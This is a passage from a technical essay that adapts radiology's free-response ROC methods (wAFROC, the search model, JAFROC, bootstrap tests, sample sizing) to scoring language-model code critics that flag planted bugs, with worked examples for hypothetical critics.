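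B wrote 24 wrong flags. Suppose a new version keeps only the top flag on each clean program and writes no wrong flags on the faulty ones, leaving four wrong flags in total. If each takes five minutes to dismiss, the programmer's wasted time falls from two hours to twenty minutes. But B's wAFROC area stays at 0.66, its AFROC area at 0.59, and its inferred-ROC area at 0.84. Its FROC area moves in the wrong direction, falling from 2.63 to 0.30.

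It is sometimes right to count one false alarm the same as many. *Connectivity-based fixel enhancement* describes a method for brain scans that runs separate statistical tests at a very large number of locations. Researchers in that field want to limit the chance of *any* false finding in an image, so the study measured the share of simulated images with at least one. It also restricted the area to false positive rates below 0.05, because higher rates were of no interest, and rescaled the result to run from 0 to 1. The equivalent in critique is an automatic gate that blocks a program whenever the critic raises a flag, since one wrong flag blocks a sound program just as twenty would. If the team will tolerate wrongly blocking up to a quarter of clean programs, the AFROC area restricted to that range and rescaled is 0.56 for A and 0.25 for B, a much wider gap than the full area gives.

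The number of flags matters when a person reads the list. The weakness is less serious when readers seldom make more than one mark on a case, as in the Pittsburgh breast-screening data, because the highest-rated mark is then usually the only one. A language model that comments on every program it reads, like B, does not fit this pattern, so the wAFROC area leaves out most of its mistakes.

Sun and colleagues found a gap of this kind in a clinical trial of software that detects lung lesions. They analyzed 344 patients, 120 of whom had lesions larger than 5 mm. The software made an average of 0.775 false marks per patient with lesions and 0.272 per patient without. About 93 of the roughly 154 false marks were therefore on patients with lesions, and the AFROC area ignores those marks. The area was about 0.90, which suggests excellent performance. They conclude that one index may not be enough,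 and report the AFROC area together with the average number of false marks on patients with lesions.

### Counting wrong flags on faulty outputs

One response is to use the AFROC1 or wAFROC1 curve, whose horizontal axis is the share of *all* outputs, clean or faulty, that have at least one unmatched flag at or above the threshold. Each planted error is then compared with the highest-rated unmatched flag on every output in the study. The AFROC curve originally used this definition, which works even when the study has few or no clean outputs. *EXTRACOLONIC FINDINGS*, a study of low-dose CT scans of the abdomen, used AFROC1 to analyze detection, because very few of its cases were normal, and the standard version to analyze classification.

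The AFROC1 areas are 0.73 for A and 0.70 for B. The wAFROC1 areas are 0.71 and 0.77, so B leads for the first time since the FROC area. B gains even though this score counts more of its wrong flags, because it never rated a wrong flag on the faulty programs above 2 and it rated most of the bugs higher than that. Comparisons with the faulty programs alone give 0.70 for A and 0.875 for B. B does worse on the clean programs, where it had wrong flags rated 3 and 4. The wAFROC1 area averages the two sets of comparisons.

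That average depends on the mix of outputs. If the study had twelve clean programs instead of four, with the same pattern of flags, A would lead again by 0.715 to 0.711. The wAFROC area would not change, because it counts false flags only on the clean programs, so it is easier to compare across studies with different mixes. The wAFROC1 area also penalizes the critic for flags on the consequences of a planted error, unless the match rule excludes them.

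It does not remove the main weakness either. Only the top unmatched flag on each output counts, so B could drop its other sixteen unmatched flags without changing its wAFROC1 area.

### Detection at a fixed number of wrong flags

Another response is to decide how many wrong flags per program people will tolerate and read the detection rate off the FROC curve at that number. Sun and colleagues describe this measure as easy to interpret and preferable for judging a test for a particular use. At 0.25 wrong flags per program, A and B both find 62.5% of the bugs. At 0.125, A finds 50% and B finds 37.5%.

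Comparing A and B at one wrong flag per program is harder. A never reaches that rate, so its curve has no value there. B's curve passes through 87.5%, but that point lies on a straight line between two observed points, because with five rating levels none of B's thresholds produces exactly one wrong flag per program.

Some benchmarks average the detection rate over several preset points on the curve. *Dataset and Benchmark for Enhancing Critical Retained Foreign Object Detection* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) does this for software that searches x-rays for sponges and needles left behind after surgery. The choice of points can change which critic scores higher. Averaged over 0.125 and 0.25 wrong flags per program, A scores 0.56 and B scores 0.50. Averaging over 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 2 instead favors critics that write long lists. With A's curve held level after its last point, A then scores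 0.63 and B scores 0.80.

A related measure is the area under the FROC curve up to a fixed limit. *Empirical plots from FROC data* objects that the limit is arbitrary and must be low enough for the reader with the fewest wrong marks, which discards much of the other readers' data. With the limit at A's last point, A scores 0.125 and B scores 0.094. But this comparison uses only two of B's 24 wrong flags and ignores three of the bugs B found.

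These objections are weaker when the limit comes from actual use. If reviewers will stop using a tool that raises more than one wrong flag per program, a limit of one is not arbitrary, and finding more bugs at ten wrong flags has no practical value. The investigator should fix the limit in advance and ask critics for enough low-rated flags to reach it.

### Penalizing every wrong flag

Bandos and colleagues tried to correct the area under the FROC curve in *Area under the Free-Response ROC Curve (FROC) and a Related Summary Index* (2009). Their index starts from that area, subtracts a penalty for the number of wrong marks, adds a reward for the share of targets found, and adjusts for target size. It measures how far the reader outperforms a hypothetical guesser who places marks at random, and is a counterpart to the area between an ROC curve and its diagonal.

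The adjustment for target size would matter a great deal in critique, because a looser match rule gives a guesser many more lucky matches. Critic B's perfect detection rate, with three wrong flags per program, is more impressive if a flag must be on the exact line than if it only has to be in the right function. But random guessing is a crude baseline for code, because a lazy critic would flag every loop and date calculation and find more bugs than the formula assumes.

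Popescu (2011), in *Nonparametric signal detectability evaluation using an exponential transformation of the FROC curve*, instead compressed the horizontal axis. In its simplest form, the transformation replaces NLF with

1 − e^(−NLF)

which stays below 1 however many wrong flags there are. An average of one wrong flag per output becomes 0.63, two become 0.86 and three become 0.95. Each additional wrong flag still costs something, but less than the one before. If wrong flags occur independently and at the same average rate on every output, the transformed value is also the expected share of outputs with at least one. The curve then resembles an AFROC1 curve. If a critic writes most of its wrong flags on a few outputs, the two curves differ.

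For A and B, the investigator can join the transformed points with straight lines and connect the last point to (1, 1), as for the AFROC curve. The area under the curve is 0.74 for A and 0.76 for B. The table compares these areas with the others and includes the shorter version of B that makes only four wrong flags.

| Area under the curve | A | B | B with four wrong flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inferred ROC | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
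| FROC | 0.125 | 2.63 | 0.30 |
| AFROC | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| wAFROC | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| AFROC1 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| wAFROC1 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Exponential transformation | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.83 |

The last three rows all improve when B drops its 20 lesser wrong flags, as they should. The AFROC1 areas improve only because no wrong flags remain on the faulty programs, whereas the transformed area would improve with every flag removed. The transformed area therefore better reflects the burden on a person who has to read every comment. But it gives every error equal weight, and it combines wrong flags on clean and faulty outputs in one average, as the FROC curve does. Such an average can hide a large difference between the two groups, as with Sun and colleagues' software, which made nearly three times as many false marks on patients with lesions as on those without.

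For most critique studies with a fair number of clean outputs, the wAFROC area is a reasonable main score if the investigator also reports the average number of unmatched flags, separately for clean and faulty outputs. In this study, that average is 0.25 for A and 3 for B, for both clean and faulty outputs. The share of errors found at the lowest threshold is worth reporting too. Sun and colleagues stress this share for software that assists a human reader, because no change of threshold can recover a lesion that the software never marked. A programmer willing to check 32 flags can find all eight bugs with B's list, but A's list contains only five of them.

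## Separating errors never noticed from errors noticed and dismissed

The critic of the sixty-line program never mentioned the reversed comparison at line 31. It may not have noticed anything suspicious, or it may have suspected the line, checked it, and wrongly decided that the comparison was correct. Its report would be the same either way, but the remedies differ. A critic that overlooks bugs has to look in more places, while one that notices bugs and dismisses them needs better judgement or a lower threshold for reporting.

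The radiological search model treats these two kinds of miss separately. It is based on Kundel and Nodine's two-stage account of how radiologists read an image. The radiologist first uses peripheral vision to take in the whole image and pick out suspicious regions, then looks directly at each region and decides whether to report it. Chakraborty (2006) turned this account into a statistical model in *A search model and figure of merit for observer data*.

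### From candidates to flags

Chakraborty calls the suspicious places "latent marks". "Candidates" is a plainer name, since each becomes a flag only if the critic decides to report it. *The radiological search model (RSM)*, a chapter of his textbook, describes the process with three parameters and a reporting threshold.

Two of the parameters describe the search. ν is the probability that a planted error becomes a candidate, and λ is the average number of false candidates per output, which are places the critic suspects but where nothing is wrong. In the model, the number of false candidates follows a Poisson distribution, which describes counts of independent events that occur at a constant average rate. If λ is 1, about 37% of outputs have no false candidates, 37% have one, and 26% have two or more.

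The critic then examines each candidate and assigns it a degree of suspicion. Suspicion follows a bell curve centred on 0 for false candidates and one of the same width centred on μ, the third parameter, for planted errors. If μ is 0, the critic cannot tell the two apart. Given one of each, it is more suspicious of the planted error 76% of the time if μ is 1 and 92% of the time if μ is 2. The critic flags every candidate whose suspicion exceeds the threshold ζ. Its confidence ratings divide the range above ζ into bands, and its report omits the candidates below ζ.

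Eye tracking shows which places a radiologist examined closely, so it can be used to estimate λ and ν. To measure μ, the investigator can show the radiologist pairs of her own earlier candidates, one real and one false, and ask which is the lesion. Chakraborty found this study hard to conduct. Radiologists remember lesions they have found, so each lesion can appear only once. A language model that keeps no memory between conversations would not have this problem.

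The values also depend on the test set. Faint lesions are harder to find, and more places resemble them. Chakraborty suggests a simple relationship:

ν = 1 − exp(−μνᵢ) and λ = λᵢ / μ

Here νᵢ and λᵢ describe the reader regardless of how visible the lesions are. If νᵢ is 0.5 and λᵢ is 2, raising μ from 1 to 4 raises ν from 0.39 to 0.86 and cuts λ from 2 to 0.5. The formula for λ may not suit critique, because a language model that reads each program in a new conversation can't learn how subtle the bugs in the other programs are. Their subtlety should therefore not affect how many false candidates it produces on clean programs.

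### Where the curves must end

*Other RSM predictions*, a later chapter, derives the curves from these quantities. Writing Φ(*x*) for the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*, the three fractions are:

NLF(ζ) = λΦ(−ζ)

LLF(ζ) = νΦ(μ − ζ)

FPF(ζ) = 1 − exp(−λΦ(−ζ))

The first two multiply the supply of candidates by the share that exceed the threshold. For the third, a clean output goes unflagged only if none of its false candidates exceeds the threshold. The number that do is Poisson with mean λΦ(−ζ), so it is zero with probability e^(−λΦ(−ζ)). Subtracting that probability from 1 gives the share of clean outputs with at least one flag.

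As the critic lowers its threshold, both Φ terms approach 1. LLF therefore cannot exceed ν, NLF cannot exceed λ, and FPF cannot exceed 1 − e^(−λ).

Suppose critic C averages 0.3 false candidates per program and critic D averages 3. C can flag at most 1 − e^(−0.3), or 26%, of clean programs, because it has no candidates in the other 74%. D's ceiling is 1 − e^(−3), or 95%. Suppose also that C reports every candidate, while D reports only those it rates as fairly suspicious (μ is 1.62 and ζ is 1.28).

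| | Critic C | Critic D |
|---|---|---|
| False candidates per program (λ) | 0.3 | 3 |
| Chance that a bug becomes a candidate (ν) | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Share of false candidates reported | 100% | 10% |
| Share of true candidates reported | 100% | 63% |
| Observed NLF | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Observed LLF | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Observed FPF | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Highest possible LLF | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Highest possible FPF | 0.26 | 0.95 |

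The two critics end at the same observed point on every curve that uses these fractions, but C never noticed 40% of the bugs, while D noticed nearly all of them and dismissed more than a third. C's curve has reached its end, but D's could continue far to the right and rise to 0.95. Extrapolating both curves in the same way would therefore give the wrong result for at least one of them.

*RSM fitting*, an unfinished chapter of the same textbook, identifies this as the fundamental difficulty in fitting the model to radiologists' FROC data. The calculation multiplies λ by the share of false candidates reported, so a higher threshold can offset a larger λ.

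Chakraborty says that most researchers in his field have difficulty with curves that stop short of (1, 1), after decades of ROC curves that reached it. He compares the search task with a blood test for diabetes. Every patient has a blood glucose value, so a doctor who keeps lowering the cutoff will eventually call every patient diabetic. If some results were lost in the mail, those patients would have no value to compare with the cutoff, and the curve would stop early. Similarly, a program in which the critic suspects nothing has no value to compare with the cutoff.

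### Rival models

In actual readings, as Chakraborty recalls in *Empirical plots from FROC data*, readers did not gradually fill the image with marks as they lowered their threshold. Before 2004 he had imagined that they would, and in his 1989 model the number of wrong marks grows without limit. In the search model, a reader with two false candidates on an image makes at most two wrong marks, because every other place seems to the reader to have no chance of being a lesion.

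Edwards and colleagues had already proposed a model with a finite list of candidates, mainly for computer vision, in *Maximum likelihood fitting of FROC curves under an initial-detection-and-candidate-analysis model* (2002). Their model, IDCA, treats each candidate as a separate case and draws an ROC curve for telling true candidates from false ones. It then produces the FROC curve by multiplying the horizontal axis by the number of false candidates per image and the vertical axis by the share of lesions that are among the candidates. For critic D, the threshold in the table gives the point (0.10, 0.63) on the ROC curve. Multiplying by 3 and 0.95 gives (0.3, 0.60), the critic's observed point on the FROC curve.

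IDCA needs a score for every candidate, which developers of detection software have even if the version in hospitals displays only the highest-rated marks. Radiologists do not report every faint suspicion, so Chakraborty considers IDCA unsuitable for them. If there is no threshold and both bell curves have the same width, the two models give the same FROC curve.

*Operating characteristics predicted by models for diagnostic tasks involving lesion localization* (2008) compared the search model and IDCA with an earlier model by Swensson on four sets of mammography software data. All three models fitted the high-confidence marks well in three of the sets, and none fitted the fourth satisfactorily. At low confidence, the FROC curves from Swensson's model differed markedly from the data, largely because they continued past the point where the software's marks ran out. This supports a finite endpoint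 for software, but it is weak evidence about people, because a program that starts with a finite list of candidates must eventually run out of marks.

### Search skill against classification skill

Chakraborty eventually fitted the search model to radiologists' ROC curves instead of their FROC curves. The shape of an ROC curve and its last observed point also depend on λ, ν and μ, and he found that this avoided the difficulty with the threshold. Chakraborty, Yoon and Mello-Thoms used the model to separate two skills in *Inverse dependence of search and classification performances in lesion localization tasks* (2012). They measured classification by μ. They measured search by how far the end of the predicted ROC curve lies above the diagonal, which is the highest possible hit rate minus the highest possible false-alarm rate. With one error in each faulty output, this difference is

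search performance = νe^(−λ)

It is the chance that the critic notices the error and has no false candidates in the same output.

Search and classification skill were computed for each combination of reader and imaging method by fitting 11 datasets. In every dataset, the combinations that were better at search tended to be worse at classification. The average Kendall correlation was −0.401 (P = 8.3 × 10⁻⁶), which means that, ignoring ties, the combination with better search had worse classification in about 70% of pairs. The ROC area had an average correlation of 0.295 with search but only 0.102 with classification, which was not significantly different from zero.

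Chakraborty, Yoon and Mello-Thoms suggest that radiologists may learn to compensate for poor search with better classification. They add that efforts to improve performance focus almost entirely on classification and might succeed more if they focused on search. *RSM fitting* describes a larger comparison, with 14 datasets and 80 readers, and also calls search the bottleneck.

But the fitting method could account for part of the inverse relation. It estimates both skills from the same ROC curve, so if it overestimates one, it will tend to underestimate the other. Measuring the candidates directly, for instance by eye tracking, would avoid this. The correlation also doesn't show that training a reader to search better would leave her classification unchanged.

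A low search score also does not necessarily mean that a critic overlooks errors. D notices far more bugs than C but scores only 0.05 on this measure, compared with 0.44 for C, because the measure also counts false candidates against the critic. A radiologist has to spend time on every false candidate, but a language model uses only some computing on one that it correctly dismisses. Reporting ν and λ separately is therefore more useful in critique.

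### Finding out why a critic missed a bug

Lowering C's threshold would not uncover more bugs, since C already reports every candidate it identifies. C might find more if it reviewed each function separately. Lowering D's threshold would uncover more bugs but also produce more wrong flags. Alternatively, D could keep its threshold and check its candidates more carefully.

An investigator can find out whether a model critic tends to overlook bugs or dismiss them by asking it about the bugs it missed. Suppose the planted bug reverses a comparison on line 31. In separate new conversations, she asks the critic whether line 31 is correct in the faulty program and in the original. If the critic objects only to the faulty version, it can recognize the bug when someone points to the line, so it probably overlooked the bug in the open critique. If it accepts both versions, noticing the line would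 not have helped. If it objects to both, the question alone may have made it suspicious. She should repeat this for many missed bugs. The critic's written reasoning can also show that it considered line 31 and dismissed the bug, though it may have considered the line without mentioning it.

She could also have the model list every suspicion in one conversation and rate each in a separate one. This records all the candidates, so she can count λ and ν directly and use IDCA. But a model used this way is a different critic from one that writes and filters its flags in a single pass, so the results may not apply to the single-pass critic.

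### Doubtful assumptions

A Poisson distribution poorly describes a critic whose lists are usually the same length. If a model always writes three flags on a clean program, it flags 100% of clean programs instead of the predicted 95%. If it writes five flags on one clean program in five and none on the rest, it averages one per program and flags 20% of clean programs instead of the predicted 63%. The investigator can check the fit by comparing the share of clean programs without flags with e^(−*m*), where *m* is the average number of flags on a clean program, and by comparing the variance of the counts with their mean. Both pairs should be equal if the counts are Poisson.

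The search model also uses the same λ for clean and faulty outputs. The lung software that Sun and colleagues studied made nearly three times as many false marks on patients with lesions as on patients without them. Their version of IDCA allows a separate average for each group.

The independence assumption is another weak point. Edwards and colleagues suggested in 2002 that it might be less radical for computer vision than for human readers. Bandos and colleagues later called such assumptions difficult to justify. Sun and colleagues agree with Edwards and colleagues, arguing that an algorithm's result in one place is unlikely to affect its results elsewhere. This argument does not apply to a language model that writes its flags in sequence, because each new flag can depend on the ones before it. One complaint about a misused variable may lead to three more, or the model may stop because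 it has already listed several errors.

Sun and colleagues simulated some dependence, and their 95% confidence intervals for the detection rate at a fixed FPF still contained the true value about 92% of the time in most settings. But the only dependence they simulated was a correlation of about 0.08 between ratings within a patient. The number of false marks still followed a Poisson distribution, and finding one lesion had no effect on finding another. They also note that dependence is a bigger problem when a reader makes many marks, as language models often do.

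Repeated runs would be a better test. Suppose a model reviews the same program 100 times and finds the loop error in 60 runs and the reversed comparison in 60. If the two detections are independent, it should find both errors in about 36 runs. Finding both in 50 would be strong evidence against independence, and the program's difficulty could not explain it because every run used the same program. If the investigator also randomizes the order in which the model reviews the functions, she can see whether finding one error early changes what the model reports later.

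If these assumptions fail, the observed curves and the wAFROC area are still valid, because the investigator computes them directly from the flags. But she can no longer be confident in the fitted values of λ, ν and μ, or in the ceilings that follow from them.

The search model also assumes a finite list of candidates, which may not hold for a language model. A radiologist may run out of suspicious places, but a language model can usually write another complaint when asked. To test the assumption, the investigator can ask for up to 5, 10, 20 and 40 problems in separate conversations, saying each time that a shorter list is acceptable. If the lists stop growing at about eight flags, the assumption is plausible. If they grow each time the limit rises, Chakraborty's 1989 model may describe the critic better.

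## Testing whether two critics differ

On the eight programs scored earlier, critic A has a wAFROC area of 0.719 and critic B has 0.656. Eight other programs would have given different areas, and perhaps a higher one for B than for A. A significance test compares the gap of 0.063 with how much the gap would vary from one set of programs to another. That variation is hard to estimate correctly.

### Why flags are not separate trials

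The simplest approach treats every planted error as an independent trial, which understates the uncertainty when errors in the same program are correlated. If a critic finds 60% of 400 bugs, the usual formula gives a 95% margin of 4.8 percentage points. But if those bugs are in 40 programs with ten each, and the correlation is the 0.2 used earlier, they provide only as much information as about 143 independent bugs, and the correct margin is 8 points. If two equally good critics each read their own set of 40 such programs, a test that ignored the clustering would declare a significant difference about 24% of the time instead of 5%.

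Wrong flags cluster too, because a critic who misunderstands a program may flag several lines for the same mistaken reason. Early free-response methods assumed that the ratings of marks on one image were independent. In *Validation and Statistical Power Comparison of Methods for Analyzing Free-response Observer Performance Studies*, Chakraborty (2008) recalls that criticism of this assumption discouraged people from using the methods. Investigators then had to choose between a questionable analysis and an ROC analysis that ignored location.

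Flags also cluster within critics. If three programmers write 600 flags between them, the study still has only three programmers, and one unusually fussy person can account for much of the result.

When both critics read the same programs, their scores are correlated because a hard program lowers both. The difference between their scores therefore varies less than it would if each critic read a separate set. In Chakraborty's simulations, power fell as the ratings within a case became more correlated, but rose as the results under the two conditions became more correlated. Both critics should read the same programs, and the analysis should keep their results for each program together.

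### Leaving out one program at a time

JAFROC handles the clustering by treating the whole output as the unit. Chakraborty and Berbaum introduced it in 2004, combining an AFROC-type score with a resampling method called the jackknife. The investigator computes the critic's score on all *N* outputs, then removes one output, with all its flags and planted errors, and computes the score again. From the two scores she calculates a *pseudovalue* for the missing output:

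pseudovalue = *N* × full score − (*N* − 1) × reduced score

A's only flag on a clean program was on C4. Removing C4 raises A's wAFROC area from 0.719 to 0.781, so the pseudovalue for C4 is 8 × 0.71875 − 7 × 0.78125, or 0.281. This is well below A's area with all programs included because A did badly on C4. The investigator repeats the calculation for every program and both critics.

| Program left out | A: reduced score | A: pseudovalue | B: reduced score | B: pseudovalue | Difference in pseudovalues (A − B) |
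|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 0.698 | 0.865 | 0.583 | 1.167 | −0.302 |
| C2 | 0.698 | 0.865 | 0.677 | 0.510 | 0.354 |
| C3 | 0.698 | 0.865 | 0.583 | 1.167 | −0.302 |
| C4 | 0.781 | 0.281 | 0.781 | −0.219 | 0.500 |
| F1 | 0.833 | −0.083 | 0.667 | 0.583 | −0.667 |
| F2 | 0.625 | 1.375 | 0.583 | 1.167 | 0.208 |
| F3 | 0.729 | 0.646 | 0.667 | 0.583 | 0.063 |
| F4 | 0.688 | 0.938 | 0.708 | 0.292 | 0.646 |
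| Average | | 0.719 | | 0.656 | 0.063 |

A pseudovalue can be negative or greater than 1, which is not a problem because the test uses only the average and the spread. Each critic's pseudovalues average to its full score. The differences between the critics' pseudovalues have a standard deviation of 0.453, and dividing by the square root of 8 gives a standard error of 0.160. A paired *t* test gives *t* = 0.39 and *p* of about 0.7. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.32 to 0.44, so the study provides almost no evidence about which critic is better.

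### The bootstrap

The bootstrap is simpler to explain and works with almost any score. The investigator draws four clean and four faulty programs at random from those in the study, putting each one back before the next draw, so a program can appear more than once or not at all. One sample might be C1, C2, C4 and C4, with F1, F2, F2 and F4, on which A scores 0.750 and B scores 0.555, a difference of 0.195. She repeats this several thousand times, and the middle 95% of the differences forms the confidence interval. Each sample must include all the flags on the chosen programs and use the same programs for both critics.

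With only four programs of each kind, the interval would probably be too narrow. In larger studies, the two methods usually agree for AFROC-type areas, but they can disagree for other scores. Chakraborty found that the jackknife gave poor results for the area under part of an unsmoothed FROC curve when there was no real difference to detect, and he used the bootstrap for that score.

The unit to leave out or redraw is sometimes larger than one output. If C1 is the original version of F1, a critic who misunderstands one will probably misunderstand the other, so the two should be left out or redrawn together. The same applies to the four versions of each program in the satisfaction-of-search design, and to two copies of one paper in which a benchmark plants different errors.

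### New programs, new critics or both

The test of A against B generalizes to new programs read by the same two critics, but not to other critics. Suppose ten programmers review the same programs with and without a model's help, and the investigator wants to know whether the model would help programmers in general. She needs a multi-reader multi-case analysis, which can treat the programmers, the programs or both as random samples from larger populations.

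| Treated as a random sample | The conclusion applies to |
|---|---|
| Programs only | These ten programmers reading new programs |
| Programmers only | New programmers reading these same programs |
| Both | New programmers reading new programs |

Radiology has two standard methods. The Dorfman-Berbaum-Metz method calculates a pseudovalue for every combination of reader, condition and case, and applies an analysis of variance to them. The Obuchowski-Rockette method starts from one score for each reader under each condition:

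θᵢⱼ = μ + τᵢ + Rⱼ + (τR)ᵢⱼ + εᵢⱼ

Here θᵢⱼ is the score of reader *j* under condition *i*, μ is the overall average, τᵢ is the effect of the condition and Rⱼ is the reader's general ability. The term (τR)ᵢⱼ allows some readers to benefit more than others. The errors εᵢⱼ come from the choice of cases and are correlated, because everyone reads the same ones. With *J* readers, the test statistic is

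*F* = MS(T) / [MS(TR) + *J* × max(Cov₂ − Cov₃, 0)]

MS(T) measures how much the average scores differ between conditions, and MS(TR) measures how much those differences vary from reader to reader. Cov₂ is the covariance between two readers' errors under the same condition, and Cov₃ is the same covariance under different conditions. Jackknifing the cases gives estimates of both. Without the covariance term, the conclusion applies only to the cases in the study, and with two conditions the test becomes an ordinary paired *t* test on the readers' scores.

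*A comparison of denominator degrees of freedom methods for multiple observer ROC analysis* (2007) notes that the two methods produce the same test statistic when they use the same accuracy measure and covariance estimates. Their *p* values can still differ because the methods calculate the degrees of freedom differently.

Toda, Hashimoto and colleagues (2022), in *Validation of deep learning-based computer-aided detection software*, treated both readers and cases as random. Twelve doctors read 200 chest radiographs, 60 of them abnormal, first alone and then with detection software. Their average wAFROC area rose from 0.746 to 0.810. The article gives the *p* value as 0.007 in the text and 0.023 in a table, both below 0.05. The separate 95% intervals, 0.668 to 0.823 and 0.746 to 0.873, overlap considerably, but the difference can still be significant because the test compares the same doctors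 reading the same images under both conditions.

The gain was significant for doctors with less than six years' experience (0.099, *p* = 0.011) but not for the others (0.030, *p* = 0.12). Showing that the software helps inexperienced doctors more would require a test of the difference between the two gains. Every doctor used the software on a second look at the image, so some of the improvement may have come from looking twice. A study of whether a model's flags help programmers would have the same problem unless another group looked twice without the flags.

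Sometimes only one kind of generalization makes sense. *Effect of reconstruction methods and x-ray tube current–time product on nodule detection* treated its images as fixed because they all came from one artificial chest. *Generating synthetic contrast enhancement from non-contrast chest computed tomography* treated its cases as fixed because it had few of them. That reason is weaker, since a small set of cases leaves a great deal of uncertainty about new cases, and a fixed-case test doesn't account for it.

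The artificial-chest study also had to limit the number of comparisons. It combined four radiation settings with two image reconstruction methods, which made eight conditions and 28 possible pairs. The study averaged over the reconstruction methods to compare the radiation settings, and over the settings to compare the methods. Because this required two tests, it lowered the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.025. The radiation setting had a significant effect (*p* < 0.001), but the difference between the reconstruction methods was not significant (*p* = 0.789). The paper notes that failing to find a difference does not prove that two methods are equal. An investigator who tests each of four language models with the same two prompts also has 28 possible pairs and can reduce the number of comparisons in the same way.

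### What counts as a reader when the critic is a model

In radiology, the same person can read images from both machines. The closest equivalent for a language model depends on what the investigator wants to generalize to.

*A new sample.* She can run the same model with the same prompt ten times. The variation between runs shows what a user might get on another attempt, but the runs are not ten independent critics, since they share the model's blind spots. Run 3 of model A also has no special connection with run 3 of model B, so the standard design, in which each reader works under both conditions, does not fit. It is simpler to average each model's scores over its runs and then jackknife the programs. Suppose the choice of programs contributes a standard deviation of 0.04 to the difference between the models, and the randomness of single runs contributes 0.03. The standard error is then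 0.05 with one run of each model and 0.041 with ten, and more runs cannot reduce it below 0.04.

If twenty programmers each write a request for a code review, and both models receive all twenty, the prompts can be treated as the readers. The conclusion then applies to requests from similar programmers. Twenty rewordings of the investigator's own prompt would not support that conclusion.

Different models can serve as the readers when the comparison is between two ways of using them, such as reviewing a whole program at once or one function at a time. But an investigator rarely has a random sample of models, and several may come from the same developer or have been trained on much the same data. It is usually safer to treat the models as fixed and report each one's result to show whether the effect is consistent.

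Comparing one model with a group of people needs a different analysis, because results vary between people but the model's recorded flags are fixed. *Standalone CAD*, a chapter of Chakraborty's textbook, describes a method for comparing one algorithm with a group of radiologists. The method has fewer parameters and avoids unorthodox use of the ordinary multi-reader software. In *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning–based Automatic Detection Algorithm*, a tuberculosis study, the researchers treated both readers and cases as random when analyzing the doctors as a group, but only cases as random when analyzing an individual doctor.

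### Does location scoring detect differences more often?

In *Comparison of free-response and ROC analyses in modality comparison studies*, Chakraborty (2002) simulated five readers and 200 cases, half of which contained one signal. He ran 100 trials with a real difference between two conditions and 100 without, and applied the Dorfman-Berbaum-Metz method to each. The results for the two sets of trials were 1.6 times as far apart with the AFROC score as with the ROC score, whether or not ratings within an image were correlated. He attributed most of this advantage to ROC analysis counting wrong locations as correct.

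The larger 2008 simulations used the search model to generate readings of 100 normal cases and 100 abnormal ones with a single lesion each. One set imitated a human reader with about one false candidate per case, and the other imitated detection software with eight to ten. In both sets, the better condition had an ROC area of 0.85 and the worse one 0.80. Chakraborty varied the reporting threshold and the correlations in 12 combinations and ran 2,000 simulations of each. When there was no real difference, every method wrongly reported one about 5% of the time, as it should. The table gives the average chance of detecting the difference between 0.85 and 0.80.

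| Method | Simulated human reader | Simulated software |
|---|---|---|
| ROC area | 23% | 40% |
| JAFROC (AFROC area) | 40% | 70% |
| JAFROC-1 (AFROC1 area) | 46% | 72% |
| Part of a fitted FROC curve (IDCA) | 40% | 81% |
| Part of the observed FROC curve | 38% | 82% |

Location scoring roughly doubled the power in both settings, although even the best method failed to detect the human reader's improvement more than half the time. *Investigation of methods for analyzing location specific observer performance data* (2008) reports a similar gap, with power of 24% for ROC and 41% for JAFROC. It also found, unexpectedly, that JAFROC could have more power than IDCA for human readers, even though IDCA uses every mark. With cautious reporting and high correlation, power was 35% for JAFROC and 27% for IDCA. One reason it gives is that the JAFROC score responds to unmarked normal images and unmarked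 lesions, which IDCA ignores.

These results depend on how the simulated reader improved. In the 2008 study, the better condition had 20% fewer false candidates and a 10% higher chance that a lesion became a candidate. Both are improvements in search, which location scores are well suited to detect. The simulator also did not model satisfaction of search. Chakraborty recommended JAFROC-1 for people and the observed FROC curve for software, but critic B, with three wrong flags per program, falls between his two cases. An investigator with pilot data would do better to simulate critics like her own.

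Greater statistical power is useful only if the score measures the right thing, and Gur and Rockette warn in their rejoinder against forcing a study into a particular form because it has more power. Suppose a new prompt helps a critic identify the faulty line more often, but the critic still rejects exactly the same programs. A location score might detect this improvement with 100 programs, but a team that discards every rejected program would gain nothing from it.

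### Confidence intervals from a fitted model

Sun and colleagues offer an alternative to resampling in their unified inference method. They note that, as far as they know, nobody has proved that the observed areas under FROC-type curves follow a normal distribution in large samples, so bootstrap intervals may lack a theoretical justification. Their method fits a version of IDCA instead. It estimates the share of errors found (*p*), the average number of false flags on a clean output (λ), and the distributions of ratings for true and false flags. With the terms rearranged, their formula for the AFROC area is

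area = *p* × E[e^(−λ(1 − F(*Y*)))] + (1 − *p*) × e^(−λ) / 2

*Y* is the rating of a flag that found an error, F(*Y*) is the share of false flags rated lower, and E is the average over flags that found an error. The first term is the chance that the critic finds an error and rates it above every flag on a clean output. The second term gives half credit when a missed error is compared with a clean output that has no flags. Propagating the uncertainty in each estimate through the formula gives a confidence interval for the area.

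Sun and colleagues tested the method on 10,000 simulated datasets for each setting, with 50, 100 or 200 patients in each group. Their 95% intervals for the area and the bootstrap intervals both contained the true value between 94% and 95% of the time, but theirs were about 3% to 7% shorter. On the real lung data, the two methods gave nearly the same interval, 0.865 to 0.926 from theirs and 0.869 to 0.930 from the bootstrap.

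The method's main advantage is that it also gives intervals for the detection rate at a fixed FPF, and joint confidence regions for two measures, such as the AFROC area and the average number of false marks on patients with lesions. But it requires continuous ratings, and the paper's intervals describe one critic at a time. Comparing two critics on the same programs would need a further step to account for the shared programs. For most critique studies, resampling whole outputs is easier and relies on fewer assumptions.

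### How many programs and critics

A pilot study gives the investigator the spread she needs to plan the main one. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference *d* between two fixed critics at the 5% level, the approximate number of programs is

*N* = 7.85 × *s*² / *d*²

where *s* is the standard deviation of the differences in pseudovalues. For A and B, *s* is 0.453. Detecting a difference of 0.1 would take about 160 programs, and detecting the observed 0.063 would take about 410, half of them clean. Eight programs give a very rough estimate of the spread, however, and the second figure could plausibly be anywhere from 180 to 1,700. The investigator should also set *d* to the smallest difference that would matter to a user, because the difference in a small pilot may be mostly luck.

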